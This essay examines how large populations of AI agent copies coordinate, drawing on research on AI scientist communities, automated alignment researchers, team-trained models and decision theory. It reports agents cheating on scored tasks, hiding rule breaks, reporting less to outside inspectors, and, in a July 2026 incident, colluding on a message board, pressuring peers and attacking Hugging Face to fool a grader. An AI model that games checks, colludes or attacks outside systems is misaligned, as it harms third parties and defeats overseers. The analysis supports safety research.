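A shared goal and a way to exchange messages are not enough to make a group effective. Researchers at the startup investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs put 50 agents into the video game Minecraft and gave them three hours to build a thriving civilization. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that they failed. Zombies killed many agents on the first night, and although dying had little effect on them, the group abandoned many of its ambitious plans. The survivors became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

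This was a single demonstration with no smaller colony for comparison, so the size of the group may not have caused the behaviour. The researchers said the behaviour felt similar to what they see when they work with coding agents. The colony also had none of the outside help that OpenAI's staff gave the mathematical agents, and with a "thriving civilization" as the goal, an agent has no way to tell when it has completed a step.

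### A research community of 936 agents

Scientific communities mostly have no common task. Their members choose their own questions, publish, and criticize each other. *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this with agents. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the attempt at alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss papers that no journal has reviewed yet. Over 12 weeks between August and November 2026, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies.

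People chose the broad topics, models and budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses and wrote the code, and each agent typically took one study from reading the literature to publication, as Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports. The studies were all computational, and most of them trained or probed small open language models. It is uncertain how much people intervened, because the laboratories reported this themselves and nobody fully verified it, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026).

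Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the studies with human papers on similar subjects from the same months. They removed the names and had two of Google's Gemini models rate each text out of 10. The average scores below come from a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*.

| Criterion | Agents' studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
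| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents' overall lead in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. One well-designed procedure therefore seems to have mattered more than adding hundreds of agents.

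The judges are also a problem. In another part of the study, 21 arrangements of AI judges that read only the text all failed a simple check that used papers with their words scrambled. The Gemini judges also read only the text. When a guest editor turned reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' own data, major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. That rate applies only to studies that had already drawn a major criticism, but it shows that a paper could read as rigorous and be mistaken.

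Agents were much better at finding errors when they ran the code. One laboratory founded its own journal, with agents as authors, editors and referees. During a pause in refereeing, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own study, found that test answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. A community of copies can evidently keep some good scientific habits without a manager enforcing them.

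New ideas were rarer. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of these studies with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted. According to Maier, 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies introduced something new, such as a method or a problem. The researchers proposed a solution that beat the best existing one in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because conferences reject papers that lack novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' work in the same way, but the gap is probably too wide for the filter to explain all of it.

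Only 20% of the 125 studies contained something new, but that is still 25 studies in 12 weeks on one subject, arithmetic. A developer could raise that number by running more agents, at least until the agents started to repeat each other, but people would then have to find the good ideas among many studies that lack them.

The agents had little influence on each other, given how many there were. They sent about 9,500 messages, or ten per agent over the 12 weeks. Chains of studies building on one another were no longer than random citation would produce. When Ahmad and colleagues showed agents each other's scores in controlled trials, the agents converged on an early leader's approach, much as Wang and colleagues' agents had copied a teammate's best solution. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. Although they had a common meeting place, there is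 little evidence that they achieved more together than they would have apart.

### One gene for each agent

Agents hardly need to communicate when a job divides into independent parts. Scientists at the company PerturbAI switched off or altered 1,947 genes in mouse brains, one at a time, and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). Together with OpenAI and the institute Scripps Research, they gave the results to nearly 2,000 agents running on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. Each agent took one gene, looked at how the cells responded and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the agents' reports into a collection they call a reasoning atlas. OpenAI announced the work in October 2026 in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover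 new leads in biological data*.

The analysis took 32 minutes. The companies estimate that people would need months to a year, but they did not have a human team do it for comparison, as IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* notes. One agent taking the genes in turn would need at most about 43 days, the total if every agent worked for all 32 minutes (arithmetic).

The many agents were also compared with a single agent that received the whole workload. In the largest test, the single agent cited 11 references and the many agents cited more than 700, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. Biologists read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that they preferred the many agents' reports in 75% of the reviews and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the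 rest a tie. The test was small, no journal had reviewed the paper, and the biologists' preferences don't establish that the reports' biological explanations are correct.

The single agent was also a weak baseline, because one conversation cannot hold the details of so many genes. Running a fresh agent for each gene, one after another, would probably have produced much the same reports as the 2,000 agents did, but 43 days later. The quality came from dividing the genes among agents, and running the agents at the same time made the work faster.

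The agents found leads for further experiments. For example, switching off the gene DCTN1, which is linked to a rare disease similar to Parkinson's, raised the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol. The agents connected this with older research in which cells made more cholesterol when they had trouble moving it around. Nobody has tested whether this connection explains the disease. A person reading about that one gene could have made the same connection, but nobody had time to read about all 1,947 genes.

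Other researchers have used even more agents. Scientific Computing World's *Stanford deploys 37,000 AI agents to create a virtual biotech* describes a system that can analyse tens of thousands of clinical trials. Its agents work in teams under one that acts as chief scientist, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*. It is easy to use many agents for this kind of work because each can read a separate document or gene.

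### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic ran the most direct test of the plan to have many copies work on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to remove one bad behaviour at a time from a small open model. The ten behaviours included deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, got a score and posted the result and its code to a forum that the other four could read.

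The score counts how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On each test $b$, the fraction of the gap that it closes is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests, so that a method could not score well by improving on only one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scored 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

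For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Another 30 runs that started from the human ideas did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

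Two things favoured the agents. They could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people submitted an idea once and never saw its score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.03, the top one would appear about 0.08 better than it was (arithmetic). Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. The low price of agents makes this attractive. Five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, at $4 an hour each, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 (arithmetic). Hardware for the training runs is extra.

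Agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, others built training data that imitated the test, and some hid that they had broken a rule. At that rate, a group of five agents is easy enough to watch, but a million agents would include 24,000 cheating at once, and a few would probably find tricks that the monitor misses.

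The study is good evidence that small groups of copies can already do useful alignment research when a test can score it. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a test could score them. They contrast these problems with tasks where people have to judge the work and may miss an agent's mistakes, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Reed's worry that copies get better mainly at what they can measure therefore still applies to the harder part of alignment.

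### Thirty thousand agents in one company

AI laboratories also use agents in their ordinary work, outside special projects like these. Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents are at work in the company at a time, three times Epoch AI's count of the combined staff of the leading laboratories. In September 2026 it also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. It said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models rated how much of each task Claude had led, so a change in the raters could account for some of the rise.

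Thirty thousand agents in a company are a population in the sense used here, but most of them presumably do separate jobs for separate employees, so they resemble the gene study's agents more than the 10,000 that worked on Navier–Stokes. Much of their work does share a purpose, which is to build the next model. At present, people hold that goal and divide the work into jobs. As Claude leads a larger share of the work, the agents do more of the dividing, and separate workers could gradually become a team without anybody having decided to start one.

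## Whether many copies pursue one goal

In the early 1970s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group whose members all want the same result but know different things, and each has to act on what it knows. Their theory leaves out rivalry and covers how much a group loses when its members can't see what the others see. If a million copies of one model pursued one goal, they would be a team in this sense.

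### One goal and different information

Suppose two copies each have an idea for a large training run, and the cluster has room for only one run. Each copy has seen the result of a small pilot test of its own idea, and half of all pilots go well. A run is useful only if its pilot went well, and if both copies launch, both runs crash. If the copies tell each other their results, they get a useful run whenever at least one pilot went well, which is three times in four. If they cannot talk, they can do no better than agree beforehand that only the first copy may launch, which gives them a useful run half the time. They have the same goal in both cases. One message therefore adds a quarter of a useful run on average, and the team should send it if it takes fewer resources than that gain is worth.

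Planning for a team is far harder than planning for one agent when a project has many steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved this for a general model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, in work dating from 2000. In their model, every agent acts at each step, and the next state of the world and the reward depend on all the actions together. Each agent then makes its own observation. A policy gives an agent an action for every sequence of observations it might have had. The planner wants a policy for each agent so that the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps reaches some target.

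How hard this is depends on who sees what:

- One agent that sees the whole state is an easy case, which a computer can solve in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem.
- One agent that sees only part of the state is harder. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.
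- Two or more agents that see different parts make the problem NEXP-complete. No fast general method exists, and an exact one would most likely take doubly exponential time.

For a problem of size 10, exponential time could mean $2^{10}$, or 1,024 steps. Doubly exponential time could mean $2^{2^{10}}$ steps, a number with 309 digits.

The jump comes from having to guess about teammates. A lone agent can summarize everything it has seen as a probability for each state of the world and choose its next action from that. In a team, the best action also depends on what the others will do, which depends on things they have seen and this agent hasn't.

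Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle that makes this concrete. Two agents have to tile an enormous grid with square tiles, where only some kinds of tile may lie next to each other. Each agent learns one position on the grid, without learning the other's, and names a tile for it. If the positions are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit. Two agents that can't talk are sure to succeed only if both have worked out the same correct tiling of the whole grid. If they could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit. (Copies of one model would have an advantage here, because identical copies given the same position would tend to name the same tile, but they would still need a correct tiling.)

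*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds messages to the model. Without communication, the planning problem is NEXP-complete, as before. With free communication, it is PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent, because the members all know the same things and a planner can treat them as a single agent that takes many actions at once.

An archive that every copy can read is the practical form of free communication, so it should bring a group of copies closer to being one agent. But Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that every member remembers everything it has seen or heard. Real copies use tokens to read, they forget, and no agent in the Navier–Stokes run could have read all the messages. Such a group is somewhere between one agent and many separate ones. Each copy moves it closer to one agent by reading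 more, but this leaves the copy less time to work.

Storing the information is also not enough. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is just as hard for three or more agents whose combined observations reveal the whole state. In their proof, the third agent sees everything but can neither act nor tell the others. Similarly, an archive may hold all the information, but it is of little use if nobody has time to read it.

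These results concern the best possible plan in the worst case, but a good plan is usually enough for a research team. They also assume a shared goal, since Pynadath and Tambe define a team as agents with no private goals. So a developer can learn from the theory how well a group of copies could pursue one goal, but not whether the copies have one.

### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group counts as a collective agent when an observer can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational choices of one agent with a goal. The test looks only at behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how the members work internally or whether they think of themselves as a group. Yudkowsky made a similar but less exact suggestion in 2008 about when to call something an optimizer.

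They begin with a *causal game*, a diagram that records who makes which decision, what each decision affects, and what each agent is trying to maximize. They then ask whether a simpler diagram, in which the whole group makes one decision, faithfully summarizes the detailed one. It does if changes to the detailed diagram have the effects that the simple one predicts.

Their simplest example is the actor-critic system, a common type of learning program. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only for a high prediction, and the critic aims only for an accurate one, so neither aims for the reward itself. Suppose three actions bring rewards of 1, 4 and 2, and the critic has learned to predict these correctly. The actor picks the second action. If someone changes the first reward to 9 and the critic learns the new value, the actor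 switches to the first action. An observer who knew nothing about the two parts could predict both choices by assuming that a single agent wants reward.

In this example, the two parts have different goals, but together they count as one agent with a third goal. Jørgensen and colleagues add that a market of buyers and sellers, or insects and the flowers they pollinate, might also count as one agent. Conversely, copies with the same goal might not count as one agent if they could not coordinate. A developer who has checked each copy's goal therefore has not yet checked what the group will do. The misleading news list in Shen and colleagues' study was a mundane example of this problem.

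The test needs a safeguard, because anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and that description makes no false predictions but no useful ones either. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. Some groups qualify as agents under one idea of rationality but not under another, and Jørgensen and colleagues think this may matter especially for AI agents that deal with copies of themselves. They also treat collective agency as a matter of degree, and measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a single agent.

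A developer could run this test on a group of research copies by changing the project's target halfway through, or closing off the most promising route, and seeing whether the group as a whole reorganizes to reach the outcome. Similar behavior across the copies would not be enough to pass.

The same difficulty arises in law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets a future version of Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, and they consult a service that runs on a GPT model, a cluster of Qwen agents and the household's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and one Claude that authorized part of the routing can't be traced. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors were involved. There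 might be one Claude, since all the copies started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

One legal account distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law would need. *Thin identity* connects each action to a responsible person. *Thick identity* sorts the AI systems into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm. Neither the weights nor the running process identifies such a unit, because the copies in a cluster may all share one goal or may work against each other.

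One proposal is a new kind of company that people own and AI systems run. The company's property would include the computing power that its AI managers need for their goals. Managers who gave control to a copy with different goals could lose that property, so they would have a reason to check a copy's goals first. Companies that checked badly would eventually run out of money. Control over resources would thus create a unit with one goal, whatever weights its members ran on. A developer's research assistants have no such property to protect, and their goals come from training and from the task they receive.

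### A company trained on one reward

Avalon-M1, a model that Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained to work in teams, is the closest thing to an experiment on copies that actually have one goal in training. One copy acts as chief executive. It plans the work, hires up to eight specialists, gives each a job title and a role description, and can dismiss them. The same 120-billion-parameter model plays every role, so the copies differ only in the text each is given.

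The copies share a file system, a message board with channels and an archive for longer documents. Any copy can also read the full record of another's work. Messages appear only when the recipient finishes its current turn. A copy can hold about 131,000 tokens, and before it reaches that limit the system replaces most of its earlier history with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens. So even with these shared records, no copy has the perfect memory that Pynadath and Tambe assumed.

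The shared reward makes this a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. The training program adds up the rewards that a team's members earn on a task and compares the total with those of the other teams that tried the same task, 16 teams in all. If the average total is 0.5 and one team gets 0.7, everything that any member of that team wrote becomes somewhat more likely in future, including the work of a specialist that contributed nothing. The program does not estimate how much each member contributed. Researchers had worried that such a signal would be too noisy to learn from, but one of the main findings is that it works for teams of up to nine.

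Zarov and colleagues trained the model for 200 steps on 147 environments, from software projects to financial simulations. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, so working in parallel helped when it got more done before the deadline. They also penalized teams that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed. The model's tendency to work in teams therefore comes partly from how they trained it.

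The table gives scores, in per cent, on four of the tests.

| Test | One agent | Chief and up to eight specialists | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate agents, one answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Hard searches | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

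With the full team, the score on proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but a lone agent that had to keep working until it had used as many tokens got almost the whole gain. Smaller teams did better than the full one, with 43.7% for two specialists and 45.2% for four. Across the 11 tests where the team did better, the lone agent got about four fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was that it took less time.

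Zarov and colleagues also put two other models, which had not had this training, into the same organization. Each scored lower as an organization than alone on 12 of 16 tests, while Avalon-M1 scored higher as an organization on 12. The other models may have done worse simply because they were unfamiliar with the tools. Still, the comparison suggests that being copies of one model with a shared board is not enough to make a good team.

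Training changed how the teams organized themselves. At first every specialist reported to the chief. Later the chief began to hire a lead engineer, and in the software projects lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the chief read it 25 times as often. The lead also wrote much of the program itself, while the others tested, reviewed and extended its work. The share of teams that reviewed their own work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

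The hierarchy kept communication manageable. Coordination took 12% of a team's working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, an increase that fits a reporting tree much better than a group in which everyone talks to everyone. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that a team with a built-in chief executive was always likely to develop a hierarchy. They cite an Anthropic test in which a hundred agents with only messaging tools also formed two tiers when working on formal proofs, but formed no hierarchy when building a knowledge base.

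### How far the shared goal went

These teams had one goal during training. To test whether the copies had become unselfish in general, Zarov and colleagues had them play games that economists use to study cooperation, in which each player has its own payoff.

In one game, eight copies each choose between a guaranteed four tokens and a joint hunt that yields more but fails unless at least six take part. The share that chose the hunt fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. The copies reasoned that the others might not take part, so they chose the safe option. They did not talk more about self-interest as the share fell. Copies that could count on each other to think alike should have found it easy to coordinate on the hunt, but each treated the others as strangers whose choices it had to guess.

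In another game, players could keep their money or pay into a common pool. Halfway through training, they contributed 81% of what they had. This later fell to 31%, then recovered to about half. When players could punish those who held back, contributions stayed above 90% throughout. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the copies cooperate when cooperation is enforced or benefits them within the game, and cooperate less when it depends on trust. Rewarding the copies for their team's result therefore did not make them lastingly loyal to one another, though it may have taught them to work well in teams that have a reward.

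The safety tests used more worrying scenarios. In the first, a group of copies could take control from a human committee. None of 2,400 copies did so, although most mentioned the option in their reasoning. In the second, at least 99% refused to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, none joined a simulated cyberattack when other agents pressed them to. At this level, the training seems to have done no harm.

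The copies became less likely to report problems to outsiders during training. Early on, every run of the takeover scenario produced a report to an independent inspector, but from the halfway point on, at most 7% did. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero. In the scenario with the falsified document, it fell from 68% to under 40%, then recovered to between 53% and 68%. The copies mostly still recognized that something was wrong. Zarov and colleagues guess that reporting declined because a reward for the team's output gives no credit for telling an outsider, but their experiments did not isolate the cause. They also did not train a comparable model to work alone, so the same decline might have appeared without teamwork. The model is small and had little training by the standards of the leading laboratories.

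Those laboratories have started doing something similar. According to Noam Brown, quoted in Understanding AI, OpenAI trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train" and credited the eventual success mainly to more general and powerful models. He has not said publicly how OpenAI divides the reward, so it is unclear whether its agents all get the same one, as in Avalon-M1. According to Understanding AI, agents that have learned to collaborate may fall into groupthink, and may also collaborate with agents that don't have their users' interests in mind.

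### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 many copies acted together though no one had asked them to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. Each agent had its own task and was meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass, came across one another and set up the message board that Crawley and Tanaka describe. A few days later many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

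Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behavior for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined.

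The agents divided the work. One agent, which had the same task as the founder of the board, became the main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. During its active periods it was the source of about a tenth of all assignments. Agents that received one often split it up and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also developed terms for managing shared equipment, such as HOLD and VETO, to avoid spoiling each other's experiments. This did not always work, and some efforts broke down into conflict. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

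A number of agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. Wijk and colleagues think these sacrifices helped the group reach some milestones that a single agent of the same ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less, because the agents already had a way to produce them. The agents were convinced that the scorer would check their records and reject any answer that came from cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, and no one on the board seems to have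 corrected the mistaken belief.

The investigators used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to help read much of the material, so the shares are approximate. There is little doubt about the group's size and division of labour.

### A common goal or a common reaction

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm of agents to a colony of bees. Bees divide tasks without orders from a queen, and he suggests it might be better to think of the colony as a single mind. Yudkowsky similarly claims that sufficiently intelligent agents will behave as one agent. On this view, the July incident was an early, clumsy case of many agents acting as one.

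A less dramatic explanation is that hundreds of nearly identical copies met the same problem and reacted in the same way. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, reports that one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents on the board were also a small fraction of those OpenAI had started, and many were there because they had impossible tasks. Each needed to fool the same scorer, so anything that worked for one would work for the rest. A 90% joining rate could then arise without a common goal, as long as each copy that read the board was about 90% likely to conclude that joining would help.

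Copies that merely react alike should repeat each other's work and put their own tasks ahead of the group's when the two conflict. Mori and Johnson's agents, which competed for a scarce resource, behaved this way. The agents on the board repeated some of each other's work, but they went well beyond reacting alike by handing out different jobs, building on each other's results and taking risks from which only others could benefit.

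The sacrifices are the best evidence for a common goal, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Many of the agents had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer in a way that the imaginary check would punish. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had almost used up their budget and sometimes putting them under considerable pressure. If all the agents had shared one goal, the recruiters would only have needed to explain the experiment. Instead, they had to argue other agents out of their own tasks.

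Not every agent went along either. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a posting of the report on LessWrong, one reader asked for the name of an agent so that people could honour it for recognizing another's activity as malicious and deciding to stay out entirely. One refusal among hundreds of agents shows that identical copies in similar positions can make different choices. The refusal did not stop the others, which is a problem for Drexler's hope that large conspiracies are fragile.

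A third possibility, that the copies are disposed to cooperate with whoever is on the board, fits the records best. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. The agents explained that the group's research would be useful to many agents and that they were generally inclined to help their peers. These reasons suggest a cooperative disposition, which one would expect from a model that has practised reaching joint objectives. A copy with that disposition doesn't need a hidden aim shared with the others, because it will take up an aim it finds on the board if that aim is not too far from its own task.

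Under Jørgensen and colleagues' test, the group probably counted as one agent for a few days. An observer could have predicted much of what happened by assuming a single agent that wanted to fool the scorer. When one approach stalled, agents tried others, and they turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there. Activity fell after the attack produced little that helped with the scorer, although many agents' runs also ended at about that time. By the same test, the goal was small. If OpenAI had told the agents on the second day that no one would check their records, most would presumably have handed in their answers, and the group would have had nothing left to do.

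Whether a large population of research assistants pursues one goal depends less on the copies' hidden goals than on what they have in common at the time. Most of the copies that serve ChatGPT's customers share no problem and cannot communicate with each other, so it makes little sense to speak of their goal. A thousand copies on one project share a problem and can communicate. Their developer gives them a goal on purpose, and an obstacle that all of them face, such as a test that none can pass honestly, can give them a second goal that the developer did not choose. That goal can start with a few copies, but to spread it has to appear where the others will read it, and most of them have to be willing to accept it. Copies that reason alike will mostly accept the same things.

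An aim can also outlast the copy that first had it. The agent that founded the message board wrote down what it had learned about fooling the scorer. About ten hours later, a newer agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget. The founder gave it the notes, and the newer agent then directed much of the work. Avalon-M1's teams disband when their task ends, and the July group shrank when its members' runs stopped. A research archive that a developer keeps for months would not have that limit, since each new copy could read what earlier copies were trying to do.
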